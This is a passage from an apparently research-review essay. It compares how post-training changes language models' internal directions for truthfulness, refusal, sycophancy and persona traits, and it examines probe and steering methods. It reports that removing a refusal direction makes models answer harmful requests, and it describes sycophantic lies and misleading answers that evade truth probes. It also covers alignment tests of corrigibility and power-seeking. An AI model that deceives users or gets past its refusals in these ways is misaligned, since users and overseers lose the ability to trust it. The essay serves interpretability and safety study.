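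The 13-billion-parameter Llama is a partial exception, although Du and colleagues describe its results as consistent with the rest. On general science statements, a refitted probe classified 79.0% correctly and the base probe only 62.8%. Steering with the base direction still worked on the same dataset, with an effect of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the model's own direction. The base direction apparently still affected the model, even though the base probe no longer separated the statements as well.

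Tests using statements about cities and Spanish words might miss a change that affected only the material in the fine-tuning data. To check this, Du and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 100 factual statements from that data and write a false version of each. In the knowledge tests, they copied activations from each true statement into the model's processing of its false version, one layer and token at a time, and recorded where this pushed the answer towards TRUE. The maps of influential locations before and after post-training had correlations above 0.996. This is good evidence that the knowledge result did not depend on using statements from outside the fine-tuning data. It has less bearing on truthfulness, because the transfer tests used the six general datasets, and a fact can appear in fine-tuning data without the training teaching the model anything about telling true from false.

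In the knowledge tests, activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying the other way often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training kept the old representations of knowledge usable and developed new ones alongside them.

### A refusal direction that mostly does not

In 2024, researchers found a single direction in chat models that appeared to control refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Many researchers assumed at the time that models learned refusal only in post-training.

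Du and colleagues used the same method. They took 128 harmful requests, such as one for instructions on making explosives, and 128 harmless ones, and computed the difference of means at every layer and token position. They kept the direction that worked best in each model and tested it on 100 requests of each kind. A response counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry".

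In Llama-3.1-8B, the base direction had a very low cosine similarity with both post-trained directions. The steering results, as percentages of requests refused, were:

| Post-trained model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 99 | 79 | 99 | 100 | 85 |
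| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B, post-trained | 99 | 59 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B Chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |

Without steering, the models refused at most 3% of the harmless requests. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that its forward transfer is limited. This conclusion fits the results for Llama Instruct and Gemma well, but not two of the other results. Removing the base direction from Qwen eliminated most refusals, although Du and colleagues count this model as a failure of transfer too. Adding the base direction made the fine-tuned Llama refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% when it was added to the base model.

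### What transfer adds to cosine similarity

Transfer tests can show that a direction works in one model and fails in the other, which cosine similarity cannot do because it is symmetric. Cosine similarity also does not depend on whether the model uses either of the directions being compared.

Two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still affect behaviour in nearly the same way. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, fitted directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The cos
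ine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and benign requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

Removing directions revealed more of a difference than adding them. After Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Many different vectors can push a model into refusing, so a successful addition is weak evidence that two models share a mechanism, while removal tests whether the model depends on the direction. This may explain why adding the base model's direction to the fine-tuned Llama had a large effect and removing it had none. Du and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned version was more prone to refusing and therefore easier to push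 into it.

Another weakness of the additions is that Du and colleagues added each refusal direction at its original length, so a short base direction would have had a weaker effect even if it pointed the right way. The effect of removing a direction does not depend on its length, so the 95% of refusals that remained in Llama Instruct are better evidence of failed transfer.

High cosines can also mislead. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes attempts to transfer refusal directions between models with different architectures, which requires a fitted map from one activation space to the other. After mapping, even random directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target model's refusal direction, because the map is biased toward that direction. Comparing two versions of one model requires no such map, but a steering test is still a useful check on the geometry.

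Steering along the refusal direction does not control refusal equally well in every chat model. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests in Cohere's Command-R and, more weakly, in a Mistral and a Llama model, but increased them in a Qwen and a Gemma model. Low readings along the direction still predicted unsafe tool use in every model, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86. Comparing refusal directions may therefore miss other parts of the mechanism that post-training changed.

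### Whether the base direction measures refusal

The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and it still refused 17% after Du and colleagues removed its own refusal direction. In the 13-billion-parameter base model, removing its own direction raised the refusal rate from 24% to 37%. Since removing the base direction did not effectively suppress refusal even in the models it came from, its failure to do so in the post-trained versions is weak evidence about what training changed. The direction was still related to refusal, since adding it to the Llama-3.1 base model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%.

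One possible explanation is that the fitting data contrast harmful with harmless requests, rather than refused with answered ones. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites several studies which find that models can represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. If a base model answers most harmful requests, a direction fitted on it may mainly reflect harmfulness, or even differences in topic and wording between the two datasets.

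A simple calculation indicates how much this could matter. Suppose every harmful request adds a vector h to the activation because the model recognises harm, and that a request the model is about to refuse adds a further vector r. If the model refuses a share p of harmful requests and no harmless ones, the difference of means is

d = h + p r.

With p = 0.21 in the base model and p = 0.98 in the Instruct model, and with h and r equally long and at right angles, the two fitted directions have a cosine of 0.84 even though training changed neither h nor r. Other relative lengths of h and r can lower the cosine, but not below

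2√(0.21 × 0.98) ÷ (0.21 + 0.98) ≈ 0.76.

On these assumptions, rare refusals in the base model could cause a moderate drop in cosine but not a very low value.

Differences in measurement could account for some of the rest. Du and colleagues took the base Llama's refusal direction from the fourth-last token of the prompt, the fine-tuned version's from the second-last and the Instruct version's from the last. They also wrapped the base model's prompts in plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels and used the official chat formats for the others. For truthfulness, they used the same layer and position in all versions. A direction can differ between tokens even within one model, so comparing the two concepts also means comparing two procedures. These differences cannot fully explain the failed transfer, because in Gemma both directions came from the last token of layer 23, and removing the base direction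 still left 87% of harmful requests refused.

Backward transfer, which applies the chat model's direction to the base model, gives better evidence about what the base model could already do. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In the Qwen and Gemma base models that Du and colleagues later used, adding the chat model's direction raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%, and removing it nearly eliminated them. The later layers of these base models therefore already turned activity along that direction into refusals. Kissane and colleagues infer that chat training mostly strengthened an existing mechanism.

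The results differed in their third model, the first-generation LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, where adding directions still induced refusals but removing them did not stop the base model from refusing. The base model's own direction also tended to produce what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model responds that it does not understand the request or cannot help. Such a direction partly measures claimed inability, which is a different concept from declining to do harm.

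The date of this model matters because its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT's release, while newer base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web. Readers of the post also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that the developers of Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the study, had added instruction data during pretraining. A comparison with such a base model leaves out any training for assistant behaviour before post-training officially began, so it could understate the influence of alignment training.

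There is also evidence that training moves the refusal direction when the base model's low refusal rate isn't an issue. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models to refuse: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about safety, and preference training. The three methods used overlapping prompts, though the set for preference training was somewhat different. In all three model families, the refusal direction after each method differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The direction differed most after training with written reasoning.

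In Gemma, the cosine between the supervised and preference-trained directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the later layers. On one set of harmful prompts, the supervised version gave no harmful answer to 69% and the preference-trained version gave none to 100%. If these figures approximate refusal rates, the formula above gives a minimum cosine of 0.98, so the difference in rates cannot explain cosines as low as those measured. The training method probably affects how a model represents refusal, at least in these experiments. Joad and colleagues' results indicate that the directions can still work the same way when added.

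The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Du and colleagues' wording implies. The vector that separates harmful from harmless requests changed a great deal in most of the models they tested. It is much less certain whether training built a new way of refusing, and in Qwen and Gemma the backward transfer suggests that it mostly did not.

Researchers could test this more directly by fitting the direction on harmful requests alone, with refused requests as positive examples and answered ones as negative examples, so that harmfulness stays roughly constant. The base model would have to refuse often enough to provide the examples, which may be possible with a suitable prompt. In a test described in the discussion under *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Pythia 12B, an open base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and 100% with a system prompt describing a helpful assistant,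 though many of these were incompetent refusals too.

### Choosing concepts that can be measured

Post-training preserved the models' internal representation of truthfulness but changed that of refusal, so a study that probed only one of these concepts would have been right about that concept but wrong about the model in general. The truthfulness result also covers only simple factual statements. In other experiments, the truthfulness direction changed when the data included lies told to please a user.

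Du and colleagues chose their four perspectives because researchers can measure them rigorously. They left reasoning and instruction-following to future work, partly because instruction-following is hard to define and hard to verify in a base model. There is a good case for this choice, because factual statements have reliable labels and the steering tests check whether the model uses the direction. Less clearly defined concepts can give misleading results, as with the honesty probes that partly detected obedience.

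But choosing concepts that are easy to measure tends to make models look stable, and requiring that a concept be measurable in the base model adds to this bias. A concept that post-training creates would be hard to find in the base model, so it could be excluded before anyone measured a change. Instruction-following may be one such concept, since teaching it is one of the main purposes of post-training. Refusal came closest to being excluded for this reason, because the base Llamas seldom refuse. Du and colleagues also found the largest change in refusal, and their refusal measurements are the hardest to interpret.

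Post-trained models differ from base models in how much probability they give to their chosen tokens. Du and colleagues tested whether "entropy neurons" could explain this difference in confidence. These are neurons in the final layer that raise or lower a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. Of the ten strongest candidates in each model, between eight and ten were the same before and after post-training, with almost identical properties. Du and colleagues concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference, and that finding the cause will take other tools. It would therefore be wrong to list confidence among the things post-training preserved, since only the proposed mechanism stayed the same.

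Researchers who select concepts by measurability can list the candidates in advance and also publish the ones they rejected, with the reason for each. Du and colleagues did part of this by naming reasoning and instruction-following as untested concepts, so readers can see that at least one was left out for a reason that makes a large change more likely.

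## Sycophantic lying and the boundaries of truthfulness

Du and colleagues found their stable truthfulness direction using short factual statements. A model can also be untruthful by giving up its own answer to agree with a user, which is one form of sycophancy. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes for factual truth detect such lies less well in chat models than in base models. Post-training apparently changed how these models represent truthfulness, but in a part of the concept that plain factual statements do not cover.

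### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five kinds of truth. Definitional truths hold by the meaning of words, empirical truths are facts about the world, logical truths follow by inference, and fictional truths hold within a story, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor. Each of these four datasets has about 1,200 statements, half of them false. A language model wrote the true statements and then falsified them in various ways, such as by adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong name, so no single word marks a falsehood. The ethical dataset has 4,000 short descriptions of conduct, and in each case the assistant replies that the act is wrong or not wrong.

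Whether a response is labeled a sycophantic lie depends on the model's own earlier answer. Ying and colleagues first gave the model multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, mathematics and medicine, and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question with an introduction from a user who claims to be an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, and prefers a particular answer. If the model first chose (A) and switches to (D) because the user prefers (D), the response counts as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same user prefers (A) and the model chooses (A) again. The model agrees with the user in both examples, so a probe that only detected agreement would do no better than guessing.

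The expectation-inverted data separate literal truth from what the user asked for. The user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user then expects false statements, Ying and colleagues label those as honest and true statements as lies.

The main experiments used logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's layer 33 activations, averaged over the response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of its own kind. Probes for each of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored about 0.55 on both unusual kinds of lie, barely better than guessing. A probe fitted on all the domains together did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe.

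The probe for expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Its training data labels true statements as lies, so this score suggests that the probe partly detects literal truth. With its sign reversed, it would detect factual truth with an AUROC of 0.72. The joint probe's success on both kinds of data is harder to explain. If activations were the sum of one component for truth and another for the request to pretend, no linear probe could rank both datasets correctly, because its weight on truth would have the wrong sign for one of them. The model probably represents true and false statements differently once a user has asked for dishonesty.

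Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told chat models to judge statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 97% of the time under an honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer in both conditions. But the instructed answer in the deceptive condition is always the opposite of the true one, so a probe fitted on that condition alone could be detecting either the instructed answer or the truth.

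### A stable direction and a changed relationship

Ying and colleagues then compared base and chat models. Probes fitted on the factual kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. If the probe readings are normally distributed, the already weak separation between honest and sycophantic answers fell by more than half, from 0.91 standard deviations in the base models to 0.43 and 0.32 in the chat versions.

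This is compatible with Du and colleagues' result, even for Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies tested. Du and colleagues compared the direction for factual truth before and after post-training. Ying and colleagues measured how well factual probes work on sycophantic lies within each version, which depends on the angle between two concepts. An example in two dimensions, again with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, shows how that angle can change while the factual direction stays fixed:

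| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, true minus false facts | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Average difference, honest minus sycophantic answers | (0.9, 2.0) | (0.4, 2.15) |
| AUROC of the factual probe on facts | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on sycophantic lies | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of a refitted probe for sycophantic lies | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The factual and sycophancy directions have cosine similarities of 1 and 0.97 with their earlier versions, so a researcher who made only these comparisons would report almost no change. Testing the factual probe on the sycophantic examples reveals the change.

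The choice of concept therefore reverses the conclusion. Researchers who tested factual statements would report that post-training preserved truthfulness, while those who tested sycophantic lies would report that it made an important kind of untruthfulness harder for a general truth probe to detect. Both findings can be correct, but neither describes truthfulness as a whole.

The evidence for the second statement is weaker in other models. A third, smaller Llama pair changed in the same direction, but two Qwen pairs showed the drop only when Ying and colleagues put a stronger penalty on large probe weights. The labels also complicate the comparison because they depend on a model's own answers. If the base and chat versions each generate their own answers, their test sets contain different examples, but if both process the same transcripts, the labels describe changes of answer in only one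 of them.

Not every changed answer is clearly a lie. A user with a doctorate in the subject gives the model some reason to reconsider, and the 70-billion-parameter chat model, which switched 8.5% of the time, did so more often when its first answer was wrong or uncertain. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only examples where the first answer had a probability above 50%, or only those where it was correct. But the model could still honestly revise an answer with a probability just above 50%. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied two older models and found that when a probe and the model's answer disagreed, at least one of them was usually uncertain. If some changed answers are genuine revisions, a truth probe should not flag them, and the lower scores in chat models might partly mean that these models more readily accept the user's answer as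 true.

### Comparing probes by their readings

Ordinary cosine similarity would not have shown which kinds of truth share a direction, because it was near zero for most pairs of datasets. It was near zero for definitional and empirical truth, although a probe fitted on the first had an AUROC of 0.99 on the second, and also for sycophancy and definitional truth, where the AUROC was only 0.60. The activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. A probe's weights along the other dimensions barely affect its output but count fully towards the ordinary cosine.

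Ying and colleagues instead used a covariance-weighted cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv ÷ (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv)).

Here u and v are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The result is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. It equals the ordinary cosine if all coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated.

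Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 5 and 0.1 and therefore variances of 25 and 0.01. For probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), the ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.80. The weighted version is

(25 − 9 × 0.01) ÷ (25 + 9 × 0.01) = 24.91 ÷ 25.09 ≈ 0.99.

| Probe weights | Ordinary cosine | Weighted cosine | Readings on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
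| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.80 | 0.99 | Nearly identical |
| (0.2, 3) and (−0.2, 3) | 0.99 | −0.83 | Mostly opposite |

Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe transfers to a new dataset by comparing it with a probe fitted on that dataset. If the two give similar readings, the first should separate the new examples about as well as the second. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine between the two probes explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

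A follow-up paper, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), proves that most of this close fit follows from the mathematics. Let s be the gap between the two groups' average readings, in standard deviations. For normally distributed readings, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), as before. If the groups are equally large and the best possible linear probe separates them very well, the weighted cosine with that probe is approximately s/√(4 + s²). Both curves flatten similarly at their ends, so one plotted against the other is nearly a straight line. An AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to a weighted cosine of about 0.41, and an AUROC of 0.62 to about 0.21.

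The relationship held across three models and three subject areas, with an R² above 0.93 each time, while the ordinary cosine's R² fell as low as 0.06. But computing the weighted cosine requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and a researcher who has those can test the old probe on them directly. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining why probes transfer than for predicting whether they will.

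If a study fits logistic regression probes before and after training and reports only their ordinary cosine, a low value is poor evidence that training changed the concept, because the two probes could still give almost the same readings. A high value is not conclusive either, as the second pair in the table shows. Correcting for each coordinate's own variance, as Tsatsos did for a related problem, may not be enough. In the follow-up, that simpler correction reduced R² from 0.98 to 0.44 on truthfulness and from 0.94 to 0.002 on general language tasks.

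The problem is milder for difference-of-means directions, which Du and colleagues used. Two group averages cannot be far apart along a dimension where activations barely vary, so such dimensions contribute little to the direction. The weighted cosine also predicts transfer less well for these directions, with an R² of 0.79. Du and colleagues' transfer tests therefore support a stable factual direction better than their cosines do.

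Researchers comparing a model before and after training must also choose which version's covariance matrix to use, since training can change how activations vary. The natural choice is the version they want to use the probe on, and computing the cosine with both matrices would show whether this choice matters.

### One notion of truth or several

Well before these experiments, researchers disagreed about whether models have a general representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier neural-network truth probe on a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. The last-layer probe classified 82.6% of scientific statements correctly, but only 40.8% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 17%, since adding "not" reverses the correct label.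 Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 52.6%, close to guessing. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

Ying and colleagues reply that failed transfer does not show that a general truth direction is absent, because a probe fitted on one kind of statement may miss it. Long and colleagues used an existing model of truth that shows how this can happen. It combines a general truth direction with a second direction that reverses when a statement contains a negation. Suppose affirmative statements have activations of (1, 2) when true and (−1, −2) when false, and negated statements have (1, −2) when true and (−1, 2) when false. A probe fitted on affirmative statements uses the direction (1, 2). It scores true negated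 statements at −3 and false ones at 3, so it ranks false negated statements above true ones. Yet the general direction, here the first coordinate, is enough to separate true from false statements of both types.

This answers the argument from failed transfer, but a successful joint probe does not prove that the model has a general notion of truth. Suppose nine kinds of truth each had their own direction, at right angles to the others, with true and false statements 9 standard deviations apart along it. A probe that weighted all nine directions equally would separate true from false by 9 ÷ √9 = 3 standard deviations on every kind, giving an AUROC of 0.98. It would look like a general truth probe even though the nine kinds shared no direction.

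The five ordinary kinds of truth must have more in common than that, since probes transfer between them without joint fitting. Ying and colleagues erased all the linearly readable information about one kind and refitted the probes for the others. The new probes still worked on their own kinds but transferred to only some of the others. Some directions are therefore shared by several kinds of truth but not all. In a separate test, Ying and colleagues removed directions that worked across many domains and found others that worked in only one. They conclude that truth directions form a spectrum from general to specific.

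The steering results favor domain-specific directions over general ones, though the effects were small. On factual questions in the 8-billion-parameter chat model, steering with domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering with general directions lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a combination of specific ones that a probe can read but the model does not use. They provide good evidence that the factual kinds of truth overlap, but much weaker evidence that the model uses one direction for both factual truth and sycophantic lying.

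### What counts as sycophancy in the data

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying share a mechanism. In 12 models, Pandey ranked the attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how strongly they responded to a user's wrong opinion and, separately, to a false statement. A median of 67% of the top heads were on both lists. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. Sycophancy probes also detected factual lying in three models with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85, but in a fourth the AUROC was only 0.61.

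These scores are much higher than Ying and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because the studies defined sycophancy differently. Two other recent papers, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), define it in other ways still.

| Source | Sycophantic example | Contrasting example |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | The model gives up its earlier answer for the user's | The user prefers the model's earlier answer, and the model repeats it |
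| Pandey | The user states a wrong opinion | The user states a correct opinion |
| *Probing and Steering* | The model agrees with a professor's false claim | The model states the truth, which in 29% of these examples means agreeing |
| *Scaling Laws* | A fixed reply agrees with a false claim | The same reply agrees with a true claim |

Pandey reads activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has agreed or disagreed. A probe could separate those examples by detecting that the user's claim is false, which is almost the same task as detecting a false statement, so high transfer between the two tasks would be unsurprising. In *Scaling Laws*, the replies are identical, so a probe could again rely on the truth of the user's claim. In Ying and colleagues' data, the label depends on whether the model changed its answer, which a probe for factual truth may not capture. The honest agreements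 in *Probing and Steering* guard against a different shortcut, because a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify them.

The definition can also determine whether sycophancy appears to come from post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that distinguishes deferring to an opinion in the prompt from giving up a correct answer after a simple challenge. The study found the second behaviour after post-training, but it was largely absent from the base models the study could measure.

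Pandey also trained two chat models to be less sycophantic. The rate of sycophantic answers fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC for transfer between sycophancy and lying changed by less than 0.026, within the margin of 0.05 that Pandey set in advance. Training can therefore greatly change sycophantic behaviour with little change in how well these probes transfer. This weakens Ying and colleagues' suggestion that the growing separation between sycophancy and other truth types may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Pandey's result does not contradict the separation itself, because Pandey started from chat models and defined sycophancy differently.

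*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive by giving misleading answers that are not false. A before-and-after study that fits probes only for truth and falsehood does not test for this kind of deception.

### Different facets of the same persona

Researchers who agree on what a concept means can still get different directions for it if they use different kinds of text to elicit it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. To find each vector, they had a model write text expressing the trait and text expressing its opposite. A second model scored the passages, and the researchers took the difference of means over those that passed.

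Three formats for the evil persona, tested on the base model OLMo-3-7B, produced directions with cosines below 0.5 with one another. One format described a malicious character called Alex and had the model continue a hypothetical situation, another had it continue a dialogue, and the third had it continue a story. Steering with any of the three directions still made the model's text more evil, by an average of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. The format affected the directions much more than the scoring model did, since replacing the scoring model while keeping the same format gave cosines of 0.93 to 0.99.

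The directions also brought out different facets of evil. Harm as a means to an end was the most common facet with all three. Lashing out when someone threatens the character's ego was more common with the description format, while the dialogue format produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. A second model, Apertus-8B, also had cosines below 0.5 between formats. Its dialogue direction produced more sadism, however, so a format does not reliably bring out the same facet in every model.

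Moskvoretskii and colleagues also traced persona vectors through pretraining. In OLMo-3-7B, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training. Their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, but they could still steer the fully post-trained model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the persona directions and post-training mainly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. The steering results support continuity, but they do not show that the directions represent the same facets of a trait throughout. As pretraining progressed, sadism became more common in the text used to compute the evil vectors, and an indirect form of sycophancy became less common in the text used for the sycophancy vectors.

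Format is a particular problem when comparing base and chat models. Researchers usually elicit a persona in a chat model with a system prompt, which a base model has not learned to follow. If they use a character description for the base model instead, a cosine below 0.5 could come entirely from the change of format. Using the same format for both models avoids this problem. Repeating the comparison with a second format would also show whether changing the model makes a larger difference than changing the format within one model.

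## Seven probed concepts out of fifteen tested behaviours

In July 2026, Elcock and colleagues trained models that had already gone through alignment training on mathematics and programming, and measured the effect on their alignment. Their results show how well alignment survives training for another task, but little about what alignment training itself changes. They tested many more behaviours than Du and colleagues, but fitted concept directions for fewer than half of them.

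Elcock and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of the four models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics problems and, separately, on programming problems. Supervised fine-tuning used reference solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program scored them by checking the final answer or running tests on the code. A third method, KL-regularised fine-tuning, added to supervised fine-tuning a penalty that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The results for this third method cover Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

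The behavioural tests cover 15 dimensions in six domains:

| Domain | Tested in behaviour and probed | Tested in behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal of harmful requests | Jailbreak robustness |
| Factuality | None | Truthfulness, hallucination |
| Stance stability | Sycophancy | Belief consistency |
| Social harm | Bias and stereotyping | Toxicity |
| Controllability | Corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking, coordination | Survival instinct, myopic reward |
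| Instructability | None | Instruction following |

Corrigibility means accepting correction or shutdown from authorised operators. Coordination is a preference for working with other AI systems or copies of oneself, and myopic reward is a preference for short-term reward over longer-term consequences. A model has belief consistency if its stance stays the same when someone rewords the question.

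### How much behaviour changed

Four models and 15 dimensions make 60 cells. Each cell holds the change from the starting model, averaged over the two training tasks. Elcock and colleagues sorted the cells with an equivalence test at a margin of 5 percentage points:

| Training | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18 | 32 | 10 | 4.96 points |
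| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 47 | 10 | 1.53 points |

After supervised fine-tuning, the changes ranged from −26.00 to +18.44 points, with about as many improvements as declines. The gap between the two methods was widest in safety, factuality and controllability.

The averaging makes behaviour look more stable than it was. If a rate rises by eight points after training on mathematics and falls by eight after training on programming, its cell shows no change. Elcock and colleagues also report results for two of the models with the tasks and the parts of each benchmark kept separate. In these results, supervised fine-tuning left only 33 of 112 cells equivalent, with 32 shifted and 47 indeterminate. The strongest KL penalty reduced the shifted cells to 13 and the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points, but 53 cells were indeterminate.

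Some dimensions had almost no chance of passing the equivalence test. Each of the two hallucination tests has 250 prompts. If about half of the answers are hallucinated before and after training, and the samples are treated as independent, the 90% interval for a cell extends about 6 points either side of the estimate, so even an observed change of zero would be indeterminate. The main bias benchmark has 58,492 questions, and the same calculation gives an interval of less than half a point either side, which made equivalence much easier to show for bias than for hallucination.

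A single margin also doesn't account for how common each behaviour was to begin with. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) divides each increase by the room the behaviour had left to increase, since that room depends on the base rate. A rise of 4 points falls within a margin of 5 points whether the bad behaviour starts at 20% or at 90%, but it takes up 5% of the remaining room in the first case and 40% in the second.

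Elcock and colleagues trained each combination of model, method and task only once, so their intervals leave out variation between training runs. They also used a learning rate for supervised fine-tuning that was two to four times the rate for reinforcement learning, and they added a small KL penalty to reinforcement learning. Some of the difference between the methods may come from these settings rather than from the kind of feedback the models received.

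### How much the seven directions changed

For six of the seven concepts, Elcock and colleagues used contrasting continuations, a method from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. For refusal, Elcock and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, as Du and colleagues had done. For each concept and model, they chose the layer that best separated the examples, then calculated the separation ratio.

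Supervised fine-tuning moved the positive and negative averages closer together for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking. The distances for stereotype and coordination changed less. Reinforcement learning left most distances near their starting values. The KL penalty had an intermediate effect. For refusal in Qwen2.5-3B after mathematics training, the ratio was 0.87 with the weakest penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

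Elcock and colleagues tested whether these changes accompanied changes in behaviour by correlating the two across trained checkpoints (saved versions of the models). All seven correlations were significant after correction for multiple tests. The last column below shows the intervals recalculated as if the checkpoints were only eight independent observations, one for each pair of model and training task.

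| Concept | Correlation | Reported 95% interval | Interval with eight independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 | −0.99 to −0.74 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 | −0.96 to −0.17 |
| Stereotype | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
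| Coordination | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 | −0.23 to 0.91 |

From these results, Elcock and colleagues conclude that when supervised fine-tuning changes alignment-relevant behaviour, it also changes how well the model separates the corresponding concepts. They tested this for seven dimensions, which included neither of the two for factuality, even though factuality was among the domains where behaviour changed most.

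### Whether the correlations can fill the gap

A researcher cannot reliably infer the missing internal results from the behavioural ones, because the correlations between internal and behavioural change are too weak even for the concepts that Elcock and colleagues did probe.

The reported intervals are about as wide as the standard formula gives for 20 independent checkpoints. But checkpoints of the same model share a starting point, and those from the same run also share much of their training, so the effective number of observations is probably lower. If it were eight, which is only a guess, the intervals for stereotype, corrigibility and coordination would include zero, and only power-seeking would remain significant after the correction for seven tests. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, dealt with the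 same problem by resampling whole training runs. Their 468 test checkpoints came from 36 runs.

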